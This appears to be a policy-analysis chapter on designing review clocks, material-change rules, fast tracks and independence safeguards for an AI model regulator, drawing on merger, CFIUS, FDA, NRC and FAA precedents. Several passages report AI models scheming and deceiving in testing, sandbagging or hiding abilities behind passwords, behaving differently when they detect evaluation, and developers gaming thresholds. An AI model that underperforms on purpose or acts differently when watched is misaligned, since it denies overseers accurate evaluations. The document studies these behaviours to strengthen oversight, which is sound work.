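In American merger review, the companies partly control the clock. The 30-day wait starts when the authorities have received both companies' notifications. Before it ends, the authorities can ask for more information (a "second request"). Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 18a*, they can then extend the wait until 30 days after they receive the answer, and only a federal court can extend it further.

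If the authorities send a second request on day 28 and the companies spend 100 days collecting documents, the wait could last until day 158. *After Responding to the Second Request*, a chapter in a handbook on merger review, notes that companies can decide whether to complete their answer as a tactic to put the authorities under time pressure. An AI developer could use the same tactic, for instance by holding back its last documents until the testers are busy with another model.

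The merger statute also protects companies from endless requests. A company that cannot supply everything can submit what it has and explain what is missing, which starts the final 30 days unless a court intervenes. A senior official with no direct responsibility for the case hears complaints that a request is too burdensome, or that staff are wrongly treating it as unanswered. A regulator reviewing AI models would need a similar official, because developers and testers will disagree about whether access to a model is good enough to start the clock.

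Foreign-investment review has a fixed limit that is too short for the hard cases. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal departments led by the Treasury, checks deals for risks to national security. Its 45-day review begins when staff accept the companies' notice, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Beginning of 45-day review period*. It can then investigate for up to 45 more days, with one 15-day extension in extraordinary circumstances. If it refers the deal to the President, he has 15 days to decide.

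The formal limit for the whole process is 120 days. But companies often withdraw their notice near the end and file it again, which restarts the count. Of the 207 notices filed in 2025, companies withdrew 61 and refiled 51, according to CFIUS. In most cases the committee had told them that the deal posed a security risk, and they wanted more time to consider the committee's conditions. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2026) found that since 2022 almost a quarter of these reviews had passed 90 days and ended in a withdrawal and refiling.

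The companies ask for the withdrawal and the committee approves it, so nobody breaks a rule. But a company that refuses to restart the clock risks having the President block its deal, so its consent is not entirely free. The restarts also make reviews look shorter in the statistics, because a deal can take 180 days under two notices without either one exceeding 90. An AI regulator should publish the total time from a developer's first application to the final decision, including any restarts.

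Government shutdowns stop the CFIUS clock too. One lapse in funding, from 14 February to 30 April 2026, affected only parts of the Department of Homeland Security but paused the deadlines for the whole committee. If several departments had to review an AI model together, a dispute over one department's budget could delay the model's release by more than two months.

CFIUS staff may reject a notice at any time if there is a "material change" in the deal. The regulation, reproduced by FindLaw, gives the example of two companies that reveal on day 40 of the 45-day review that the buyer will also acquire a division doing classified work. If staff rejected the notice, the companies would have to start again. This rule stops companies from adding the most sensitive part of a deal at the last minute, but a similar rule for AI could punish a developer for repairing its model.

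### The version tested and the version released

Developers often keep training a model while outsiders test it, partly to fix problems the testers find. The results may then apply to a checkpoint, or saved version, that the public never uses.

This happened with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Apollo Research tested an early checkpoint and advised Anthropic not to release it because it schemed and deceived so often (Wiggers, 2025, *A safety institute advised against releasing an early version of Anthropic’s Claude*). Anthropic said several more rounds of training had largely resolved the problems it found during development. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* praised the openness of Anthropic's report but criticised the company for not hiring Apollo again to test the final model.

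Apollo's warning was useful even though Anthropic never released that checkpoint. But a regulator could not have used it to decide whether to approve the final model. The regulator would have had to either block the model without accounting for the later training or approve it on Anthropic's word that the training had worked.

Reviewing an early checkpoint can also make a model look safer than it is. UK AISI reviewed an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the later one, which could have had this effect.

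Developers now give more detail about which version they tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 states that its results come from the final versions unless it says otherwise. The *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) for their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, adds that outside evaluators test "different iterations", which may or may not include the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Tests of a version without that training do not show how well the released product will resist misuse.

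Even after the weights are final, a product's behavior can still depend on its safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Mythos 5 scored far above an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, on tasks such as exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because its safeguards detected these tasks and passed them to that older model. If the safeguards failed or Anthropic removed them, Fable's users could get Mythos's abilities without further training.

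Safeguards can change quickly. Within two days of launching Fable 5, Anthropic had changed how its safeguard against developing rival AI models worked and rewritten the relevant parts of the model's system card.

A model's behavior also depends on its system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer gives it. Anthropic found that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models, and it largely dealt with this by updating the system prompt on its own website. If another company built an app on the same model without those instructions, its users might not benefit from the fix.

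A model can also become more dangerous when a developer connects it to new tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Giving it more inference compute (the computing power it uses while working on a task) can have a similar effect. In July 2026, UK AISI warned that low-budget tests could understate a model's hacking abilities, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). If testers spend $100 on compute for each task and a criminal later spends $10,000, the test may be a poor guide to what the criminal can do with the model.

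A regulator has to approve a configuration, which includes the weights, safeguards, system prompt, permitted tools and a limit on inference compute. Where users can download the weights, only the weights stay fixed, so testers should assume that someone will remove the safeguards and exceed the compute limit.

### A new version on day 30

Suppose a regulator has 45 days to review a model and the developer submits a new checkpoint on day 30. If the deadline stays the same, testers have 15 days with the version the public will use. A full reset gives them 45 days and ends the review on day 75. A 15-day extension gives them 30 days and ends it on day 60.

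The date of the change makes a large difference. The table adds a rule that guarantees testers at least 30 days with the final version.

| Rule | New version on day 10 | New version on day 30 | New version on day 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reset | Ends day 45, 35 days left | Ends day 45, 15 days left | Ends day 45, 1 day left |
| 15-day extension | Ends day 60, 50 days left | Ends day 60, 30 days left | Ends day 60, 16 days left |
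| Full reset | Ends day 55, 45 days left | Ends day 75, 45 days left | Ends day 89, 45 days left |
| At least 30 days for the final version | Ends day 45, 35 days left | Ends day 60, 30 days left | Ends day 74, 30 days left |

If changing the model did not reset the review clock, a developer could submit a harmless checkpoint on day 0 and replace it on day 44. A full reset prevents this, but if a developer found a flaw on day 30, fixing it immediately would delay approval by 30 days. The developer might say nothing and fix the model after approval, when users would already have the flawed version.

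A fixed extension is simple, but it gives testers more time than they need after an early change and too little after a late one. The FDA's three-month extension has the same weakness. A guaranteed minimum review time after each change works better. It resembles the merger rule, which gives the authorities up to 30 days after they receive the information they requested.

The right extension depends on how much of the earlier testing still applies. If a new version arrives on day *d* and a share *s* of the earlier work carries over, the extension needed to match a full review is:

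extension = d(1 − s)

In the example, *d* is 30 days. If half the work carries over, the developer should wait 15 more days. If 90% carries over, three days are enough, and if none does, testers need the full 30. Testers could estimate *s* by comparing both versions' results on their quick automated tests. But they would still have to guess about dangers that those tests don't measure, and the developer would argue for a high figure. A guaranteed minimum avoids that argument, though it will sometimes be too long or too short.

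The law should also limit the number of changes. Under the 30-day guarantee, a developer that submitted a new version every three weeks would never finish its review, and it would occupy testers whom other companies were waiting for. Congress could allow one extension, as the FDA does, and require a developer that changes the model again to reapply. The regulator should not be able to gain unlimited time by demanding one alteration after another. The FDA normally reserves extensions for changes that could lead to approval, and the same rule would help here.

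### What counts as a material change

The extension should apply only to a material change, one large enough to affect the result of the safety review. If correcting a typo in a system prompt gave testers another 30 days, developers would stop making small improvements. But under any definition, developers could avoid an extension by keeping their changes just small enough not to qualify.

The law could treat a version as new if its further training used more than a set share of the original computing power, such as 1%. Developers record their computing use, so a regulator could check this fairly easily. However, a small amount of training can remove a model's refusals or teach it a specialised skill, so some of the most dangerous changes would fall below the threshold. A developer could also stay below it by dividing its training into five runs of 0.9% each. The law could prevent this by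 counting all training since the version that testers last examined. But a developer could still use a second, more powerful model to produce excellent training material and count only the final training step, which uses little computing power.

Changes in benchmark scores are closer to what the regulator cares about. The law could treat a version as new if any score on a list of dangerous skills rose by three percentage points. But a score of 98% cannot rise by three points, however much more capable the model becomes, so a developer would prefer a list of easy benchmarks. The developer could also train the model to do badly on the listed tests while improving at similar tasks.

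Random variation can also make identical models score differently. If two identical models each answer a fresh set of 500 questions, with an even chance of getting each one right, their scores will differ by more than three points about a third of the time. With ten such independent benchmarks, at least one pair of scores would differ by that much in about 98% of comparisons. Using the same questions for both versions would reduce the variation, but the developer might then train on them. The regulator should therefore run the comparison itself, with enough unpublished questions to give a reliable answer.

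The third test is whether the developer has altered the safeguards. This covers changes that use almost no computing power, such as letting more customers use a less restricted version. But developers need to update safeguards quickly when someone discovers a way around them. If each update restarted the review, developers would have a reason to leave known weaknesses in place.

A rule that lets developers strengthen safeguards immediately but makes them wait before loosening them would be hard to apply, because many updates do both. A developer might adjust a classifier to block fewer harmless programming questions and describe this as a correction, even if the change also lets more attacks through. A seemingly small drop in the share of attacks it blocks, from 99% to 98%, would double the number that get through.

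It would be safest to treat a change as material if it meets any of the three tests. The regulator should compare each change with the last version it examined, so that a developer cannot make a large change in small steps. New tools and a higher limit on inference compute should also count, since they can change what a model does without affecting anything the three tests measure. An official outside the testing team could settle disputes within two working days.

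### Freezing a version

Testers can use a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file, to check that a model has not changed. Changing even one number in the file produces a different string, and finding another file with the same string is practically impossible.

The developer would calculate a hash of the model's weights on the first day and send that hash to the regulator. Before release, an inspector would calculate the hash again from the copy on the developer's servers. If the two hashes matched, the weights would be the ones testers had examined. The developer could keep training a separate copy during the review but could not release that copy under the same approval.

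A hash of the weights would not distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5, so the developer would also have to submit hashes of the safeguards, system prompt and settings, along with a list of tools. Testers who only send questions to a company's servers also cannot tell which files those servers are using. They would need to inspect the servers or run the model themselves.

Hashes also flag harmless changes. Developers often store a model's weights less precisely to make it cheaper to run, which changes the hash but may barely affect behaviour. If the hashes don't match, the regulator should ask what changed, but the mismatch alone should not restart the review.

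### Rolling review

Freezing a model for 45 days is expensive for the developer, but testers can do some of the work earlier. In the FDA's "rolling review," as with its priority vouchers, staff can read finished parts of a drug application early, but the clock starts only when the application is complete, according to *Rolling Review*, an archived FDA presentation slide.

The FDA has also tried a two-part procedure for companies seeking approval for a new use of an existing drug. The company sends most of its application about two months early, and the clock starts when it sends the final study reports and summaries. In return, the FDA aims to decide at least a month sooner than its usual six months for a priority application, as FDA Law Blog's *The FDA PDUFA VII Goals Letter (FY 2023-2027)* explains.

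An AI developer could similarly submit an early checkpoint a month before the final version. Testers would use it to set up their software, write suitable tasks and look for obvious dangers. When the frozen version arrived, they would repeat the important tests and spend the rest of the time on whatever had changed. If this preparation saved 15 days, the formal review could take 30 days instead of 45.

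The early work would still cost money, and some of it would be wasted if the model changed a lot. Apollo's experience with Opus 4 also suggests that testers should use a bad result on an early checkpoint to decide where to look, but that the regulator should base its decision on the version the developer wants to release. Good early results call for the same caution, since later training can add abilities as well as remove faults.

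### Changes after approval

Developers will keep updating a model after release, so a law that barred changes to the approved version would be unworkable. The FDA has faced this problem with medical devices that use AI, such as software that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans. In December 2022, Congress authorised "predetermined change control plans", which let a manufacturer get approval for future changes in advance.

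The FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan describe the changes the manufacturer intends to make, explain how it will develop and test each one, and assess the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan. For example, the maker of the stroke software might retrain it on images from a new type of scanner and release the update only if it still detected a specified share of strokes. To have the software diagnose tumours as well, the maker would probably need a new application.

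This approach would suit an AI model's safeguards. A developer could get advance permission to update them against new kinds of attack, provided each update passed a fixed set of tests and the regulator received the results within a day. The permission would not cover further training to make the model more capable, a higher compute limit or access to powerful new tools.

The comparison is weaker for the model as a whole. Stroke software has one job, so its maker can measure whether an update does that job better or worse. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and an update that improves one may create a danger nobody thought to include in the plan.

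Small losses can also accumulate under a change plan. Suppose the plan lets the share of attacks that a safeguard blocks fall by half a percentage point from one version to the next. A safeguard that initially blocks 99% of attacks could block only 94% after ten permitted updates, letting through six times as many. The plan should require that every update be compared with the version the regulator approved, and that a new review begin once the total loss exceeds a fixed limit.

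## Should lower-risk models get a shorter review?

A reviewer that gives lower-risk models a shorter review has more time for the dangerous ones, provided it can tell them apart. This is hardest near the threshold between the two groups, where a small testing error could decide whether a model gets five days of review or 30. A fast track for AI would therefore need full reviews of some randomly chosen fast-track models and a way to recall a model for more testing.

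### Small reactors

The NRC proposed a fast track for small reactors in spring 2026. Its Part 57 rules would cover microreactors, which produce from a few kilowatts to several tens of megawatts, and other reactors with "comparable risk profiles". The NRC (2026) projected that companies could get construction permits and operating licences in 6 to 12 months. That period would start when the agency accepts an application, according to E&E News' *NRC proposed rule aims for speedier microreactor licensing*.

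A reactor design has to pass two tests to qualify. An accident must not expose anyone outside the plant's restricted area to more than 1 rem of radiation, roughly what an average American gets from natural sources in three years. The reactor must also hold no more than 10 metric tons of uranium, thorium and plutonium. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 57*, which argues for the proposal, stresses that a design failing either test must use another set of rules.

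Much of the time saved would come from combining steps. The company would submit its final design and operating plans at the start, and the agency would do one safety review and hold at most one hearing for both permit and licence (NRC 2026). The agency could also treat questions it had settled for the first reactor as settled for later copies, so that it reviewed only the new site and applicant. But if it missed a flaw in the first review, it would not look for it in later ones, and every copy would have it.

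The attorneys general of nine states and the District of Columbia (2026) objected that the NRC had never defined "comparable" risk, that many of the designs were largely untested, and that applicants could choose their own definitions and design standards. They argued that if the NRC doesn't yet know enough to write specific safety criteria for each type of reactor, it should slow down and apply stricter standards until it does.

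The NRC's best reply is that a small reactor can do only limited harm even if reviewers miss something. But this depends on the dose estimate, which is calculated for accidents in reactors that mostly don't exist yet. The fuel limit is a cruder guide to danger but much harder to get wrong, so it makes sense to require both. The final rule is planned for 26 January 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's September timetable, so nobody has yet seen how well the sorting works.

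### Another agency's approval

A regulator can also save time by relying on work another agency has already done. Executive Order 14300 told the NRC not to revisit risks that the Energy Department or the Defense Department had already addressed when approving a reactor design. The NRC finalised a rule for such designs in October 2026.

Under the NRC's final rule, a company may cite the earlier approval as evidence that its reactor's safety features work. The company must show how that approval satisfies the NRC's requirements and explain any differences in the design, site, hazards or safety assumptions. When it proposed the rule in April, the NRC (2026) expected to avoid repeating technical reviews of the same scope, but it could not usefully estimate the savings.

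Beyond Nuclear (2026), a group that opposes nuclear power, and 12 other organisations argued that the proposal would let the NRC accept other agencies' safety findings without checking them. They also objected that it relied on a reactor functioning "safely" without defining the term, when the law requires "adequate protection" of the public. After receiving 136 comment submissions, the NRC clarified that applicants must still meet every legal requirement, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). That answers the second objection better than the first, because staff still have to decide how closely to check other agencies' work.

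One supporter, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, recommended in its *Public Comment on NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized* (2026) that an earlier approval inform the NRC's safety decision but never replace it. The alliance noted that the departments' reviews may differ from the NRC's in scope, for example on siting, emergency planning and dismantling the plant.

The value of an earlier approval also depends on the standards behind it, which can change. Brumfiel (2026), in *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*, reported that the Energy Department had cut more than 750 pages, about two-thirds, from its reactor safety and security orders. It shared the new versions with the companies it regulates before publishing them. Experts who reviewed the orders for NPR found that several changes loosened protections. The department was trying to get three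 test reactors running by 4 July 2026, so it had a reason to approve them quickly.

NRC chairman Ho Nieh told reporters that the new rule was "not a shortcut" and that the agency's reviews could be stricter on some questions, such as the effects of a severe accident. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists called the NRC's procedures "far more rigorous and transparent" than those of the two departments (Reuters, *US nuclear power regulator allows applicants to include data from agency projects*, 2026).

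An AI reviewer could face the same choice with results from UK AISI or the NSA. It could safely reuse a detailed record of what testers tried and how the model responded, if they tested the same version. It should be more careful with a bare conclusion that the model was safe, because the other agency may have looked for different dangers or accepted more risk.

### Chains of similar devices

The FDA gives many medical devices a shorter review if they are similar to one already legally on sale. Under this "510(k)" route, the company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to the existing one, which means that it has the same intended use and that any technical differences don't raise new kinds of safety questions. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company, compared with 180 days or more for the full review that the riskiest devices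 need.

This works well for a new version of a familiar thermometer. But the older device may have reached the market because it resembled an even older one, and nobody may ever have thoroughly tested the first device in the chain. The Supreme Court noted in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that the procedure focuses on equivalence, not safety.

The DePuy ASR XL, an artificial hip whose metal surfaces rubbed against each other, shows what can go wrong with a shorter review. DePuy did not have to test the hip in a clinical trial before selling it, and recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (2013), Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced its approval back through dozens of earlier devices over more than five decades.

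AI models could drift much faster. Suppose a new model can skip full review if the longest hacking task it can complete is no more than 20% longer than the last approved model's. If the first model could complete two-hour tasks, its tenth successor could complete tasks of more than 12 hours without a full review along the way. At four releases a year, this would take two and a half years. The 20% limit should therefore apply to the total change since the last full review, as with updates after approval.

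### Ways to sort AI models

A law could sort AI models by training compute, measured capability, closeness to a reviewed model or release conditions.

| Way of sorting | When the reviewer can know the result | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Small models that learned from larger ones |
| Measured capability | After several days of testing | Abilities that testers fail to bring out |
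| Closeness to a reviewed model | After a quick comparison | Many small changes that add up |
| Release conditions | When the developer applies | Theft, misuse inside the company, or a wider release later |

A fixed compute threshold could become outdated quickly. If the computing needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, matching today's 10²⁶-operation models would take less than 4 × 10²⁴ operations three years from now. A model trained with that much computing would fall below the European threshold and those in three of the US bills.

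A compute threshold also catches large systems that pose little danger. The Center for AI Policy's model bill had a fast track for those unlikely to pose a major security risk, such as software for self-driving cars or fraud detection. Their developers could fill in a short form instead of going through the ordinary permit process. This is sensible for software that does one job, but it would be risky for a general-purpose chatbot, because a developer's description of the model's purpose doesn't limit what users can do with it.

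Executive Order 14409 sorts models by measured capability, and its threshold for hacking capability is classified. The secrecy makes it harder for a developer to train a model to score just below the threshold, but it also means developers can't predict which of their models will qualify.

Release conditions affect how much harm a capable model could do. A model available only to 50 vetted hospitals is harder to misuse than the same model on a public website. But the developer could open it to everyone the day after approval, so a shorter review should permit only the release that the developer described. Nobody can withdraw downloadable weights once they are released, so models released this way should get a full review unless they fall far below every capability threshold.

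The best approach would combine these methods, as Part 57 combines a fuel limit with a dose limit. Compute could determine which developers must apply, and officials could also require review of a smaller model that seemed dangerous. A short capability test would then determine the length of each review.

### Near the threshold

Even when no one cheats, a test can assign a model to the wrong level of review. Suppose the reviewer asks a model 200 questions about a dangerous skill and requires a full review if the model gets at least half right. A model that would get 52% right in the long run should have a full review, but it would score below 50% by chance about a quarter of the time. If the developer could run three such tests and submit the lowest score, the model would avoid full review about 60% of the time.

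The reviewer could reduce these mistakes by giving a full review to any model that scores 44% or more. The 52% model would then get the shorter review only about 1% of the time. But a safer model with a true score of 45% would face a full review 64% of the time, instead of 9%. This safety margin takes up the reviewer's time and delays some harmless products. With more questions, the reviewer could use a smaller margin, and writing them is probably less work than doing extra full reviews.

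Deliberate underperformance, or "sandbagging", is harder to deal with than chance. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while keeping their scores on ordinary tests. They also trained models to hide particular abilities unless the user gave a password. A dishonest developer could do the same to get a shorter review, and a model might underperform without being told to if it detects signs that it is being tested.

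Asking more questions would not reveal a hidden ability, because the model could fail those too. Testers can look for odd gaps, such as when a model writes excellent software but can't find simple security flaws in it. They can also briefly train the model on the skill being tested. Greenblatt and colleagues, in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), found that a few good demonstrations were often enough to recover a hidden ability. Black-box access rules out such training, so a developer that offers nothing more should not qualify for the fast track.

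A correct result can also go out of date. If a model scores 40% in March and someone builds a tool in June that raises its score to 55%, the model belongs in the full-review group even though its weights haven't changed. During the screen, testers should give models the best available tools and prompts, but they can't use tools that don't exist yet. Approval from a shorter review should therefore expire after, say, six months unless the model passes a new screen.

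### An example with four teams

Suppose a reviewer of AI models has four testing teams, with staff working in shifts so that each team is active every day. That gives it 1,460 team-days a year. If developers submit 60 models in a year and a full review takes one team 30 days, reviewing them all would take 1,800 team-days, 340 more than the reviewer has.

If a team first spends five days screening each model and clears half of them, screening takes 300 team-days and full reviews of the other 30 models take 900, for a total of 1,200. The wait falls from 30 days to five for cleared models but rises to 35 for the rest. Screening saves time only if it clears more than ten models, and the work fits within 1,460 team-days only if it clears at least 22.

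The screen will sometimes be wrong. Suppose 12 of the 60 models are dangerous and the screen wrongly clears one dangerous model in twenty. On average, 0.6 dangerous models a year would reach the public after only a five-day check. If the mistakes are independent, there is a 46% chance of at least one such release in the first year and a 95% chance within five years.

The table compares this with two alternatives, assuming that full reviews catch every danger and that developers may release any model the reviewer has no time for.

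| Arrangement | Team-days needed | Team-days available | Dangerous models released per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reviews only, four teams | 1,800 | 1,460 | 2.4 |
| Screen first, four teams | 1,200 | 1,460 | 0.6 |
| Full reviews only, five teams | 1,800 | 1,825 | 0 |

With four teams, the screen is safer than trying to review everything, which would leave 12 models, chosen by chance, with no review. If the law instead barred release until the review was finished, no dangerous model would be released, but the backlog would grow by about 11 models a year.

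A fifth team would remove the need for a screen. Congress should weigh the cost of that team and the longer wait for harmless models against the harm that 0.6 dangerous models a year could do. If one of those models could help someone cause a pandemic, the extra team would be worth the money. In practice, five teams would have almost no spare capacity when several companies launched at once, so even a well-funded reviewer might want a screen for its easiest cases.

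### Making the screen safer

The screen in the example leaves 260 team-days unused, enough for eight more full reviews. The reviewer could use these reviews on cleared models chosen at random. If it did so before release, it would catch about a quarter of the dangerous models the screen missed, reducing the yearly average from 0.6 to 0.44. Developers would also have less reason to cheat on the screen, since they could not know whether a full review would follow.

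However, random reviews are a slow way to measure the screen's accuracy. If eight of them found no dangerous models in the first year, the reviewer could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 31% of cleared models were dangerous. After five years of such results, the limit would still be about 7%. The reviewer could learn more by running the screen on models it already knew to be dangerous, including some it had trained to hide their abilities. If the screen caught 59 such models in a row, the reviewer could be 95% confident that it missed fewer than 5% of models of that kind.

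A model should get a full review when the evidence about it is unclear, such as when its scores fall within the safety margin, related skills show unexplained gaps, or testers disagree. These models and the random reviews would share the eight spare places, so the reviewer might keep three for random checks and five for doubtful models. If more than five models were doubtful, the reviewer should ask for more staff or make developers wait rather than relax the margin, which would put the least certain cases on the fast track.

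Officials also need the power to order a full review later, even after the model is released. A new way around the model's safeguards, a serious incident or the failure of a closely related model should each be enough to justify one. The developer could usually keep selling the model during the review, but if the danger is severe, the reviewer should be able to suspend access without waiting for the results.

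## How can the reviewing body stay independent of developers?

A reviewer depends on a developer if the developer can withhold the model, choose or dismiss the testers, or supply most of the evidence. Congress could remove the first two kinds of dependence without making reviews much longer. Reliance on the developer's evidence is harder to remove because a reviewer can't realistically repeat every test a developer runs. American aviation regulators relied heavily on Boeing's own checks of the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft later crashed.

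### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it, but manufacturers' engineers do much of the checking on the agency's behalf. The FAA used to appoint these engineers, and they dealt directly with the agency. Under a system that took full effect in 2009, Boeing chose them and they reported to Boeing managers. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office overseeing it had about 45.

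Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in 2012. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first left 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing, and later raised the number to 79 of 91. The FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017.

One 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. During development, Boeing had changed MCAS so it could move part of the tail about four times as far each time it activated, but key FAA staff did not know. A panel of aviation authorities from several countries concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

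Boeing's engineers were also under pressure. In a 2016 company survey, cited in a House committee's report on the crashes, 39% of the responding engineers who acted for the FAA perceived potential "undue pressure". Some 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

Delegation does not fully explain the crashes. FAA guidance let Boeing assume that pilots would recognise a failure and react within seconds. Manufacturers also did much of the certification work during the more than nine years, ending in April 2018, in which no passenger died in an accident on an American airline. The FAA's acting head told senators in 2019 that doing all of that work in-house would take 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion.

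Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The FAA must now approve each engineer the manufacturer selects and give the engineers advisers they can contact directly. Managers who interfere with the engineers' work can face fines. The FAA must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates compliance decisions on critical design features. In 2024, an expert panel set up under the act found that Boeing's managers had fewer opportunities to retaliate against these engineers, but still had some.

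An AI developer could cause the same problem by loosening a safeguard after its safety team had tested it and not telling the regulator.

### What drug fees show

The FDA's critics argue that it has become too close to drug companies because the companies pay for much of its work. The fee for a full new drug application was about $4.7 million in fiscal year 2026, and fees cover roughly two-thirds of the agency's spending on human drugs.

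A company pays the application fee whether the FDA approves or refuses the drug, so a refusal does not directly cost the agency money. Companies have more influence when the fee law comes up for renewal every five years. The FDA negotiates its review goals with industry representatives before each renewal, and it would lose many of its reviewers if Congress let the fees lapse.

Research has not shown that the fees themselves make drugs less safe. The Government Accountability Office found in 2002 that manufacturers had withdrawn, for safety reasons, 3.1% of the drugs approved in the eight years before the fees and 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after. A 2014 study by Cassie Frank and colleagues, which also counted new black box warnings, found a larger difference. Within 16 years, about 27 in 100 drugs approved after the law had received such a warning or left the market, compared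 with 21 in 100 approved before it. But the law introduced fees, deadlines and extra staff together, so comparing drugs approved before and after it cannot isolate the effect of who paid.

The evidence on individuals' financial ties is more direct. Genevieve Pham-Kanter examined votes by the FDA's outside advisers from 1997 to 2011. Advisers with a financial interest only in the company whose product was under review had about 1.5 times the odds of voting for it. Those with ties to several companies showed no such bias. This is a correlation, but it suggests that payments from one developer threaten a reviewer's independence more than a levy on the whole industry would.

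### Access on the developer's terms

Taxpayers fund CAISI and UK AISI, so developers cannot cut their funding or dismiss their testers. But under voluntary agreements, developers can withhold a model, as Anthropic did when it released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to UK AISI. A tester that embarrasses a company might get less time with its next model. There is no public evidence that either body has softened a finding for this reason, though outsiders would struggle to tell if one had.

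Voluntary access can also break down over unrelated disputes. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in May that Anthropic's legal fight with the Pentagon might complicate any agreement for the Commerce Department to evaluate its models. Developers also have some influence over how the government tests their models. Forlini (2026) reported that the White House went over its framework for vetting models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others in August, but did not plan to publish it.

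Testers also depend on the developer when they question a model on its servers. The developer can limit how fast they work and may be able to read their questions, and reading them could help it train later models to pass. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that METR has said it takes no funding from frontier labs, but METR has disclosed receiving free model access and computing credits from OpenAI and Anthropic.

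Models may respond differently to insiders. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks but told them different things about who the user was. When the supposed user worked at an AI lab, the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length, according to Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. The effects were small on average, but testers who work through company accounts should repeat some tests as ordinary users.

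### People who move between the two

Few people know how to test a frontier model, and many of them have worked for a developer or know people who work for one. Eighteen people wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how governments can check AI companies' claims. By the time it came out in November, one had moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI and a third to a California state agency.

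METR has similar ties. Curi reports that a lead outside investigator of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said he joined the board after the investigation ended. METR has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR from reviewing Anthropic.

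Research on other agencies is mixed on how the prospect of a private-sector job affects reviewers. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But a study of lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, found that those who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher on the companies they pursued, perhaps because toughness showed their skill. An AI tester might impress a future employer by finding a serious flaw, or by being easy to work with.

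### The September 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal safety controls, a team to check them, an independent board committee to oversee the work, and an "independent external auditor or evaluator", according to *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026). Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no legal requirements, though it leaves open the possibility that Congress will later turn these steps into law.

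The original document set no deadlines. In December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their technical controls in place by 31 January 2027. But according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), nothing requires the auditors to finish by a particular date. A company could therefore keep its promise even if an auditor hired on 31 December delivered its first report in 2029.

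The auditor is also required only to assess whether the company's controls work as intended, so it could give a good report to a company whose controls work as designed but are too weak. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that companies can define the scope of their own oversight.

Desai (2026) notes in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could therefore help design a company's safeguards and then audit them. Desai's own firm sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the accord does leave these points undefined. Two weeks before the accord, ARI and other groups had urged the Senate to require independent audits.

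Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires. It gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can remove information in categories agreed in advance, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. This gives readers some warning if Anthropic removes too much.

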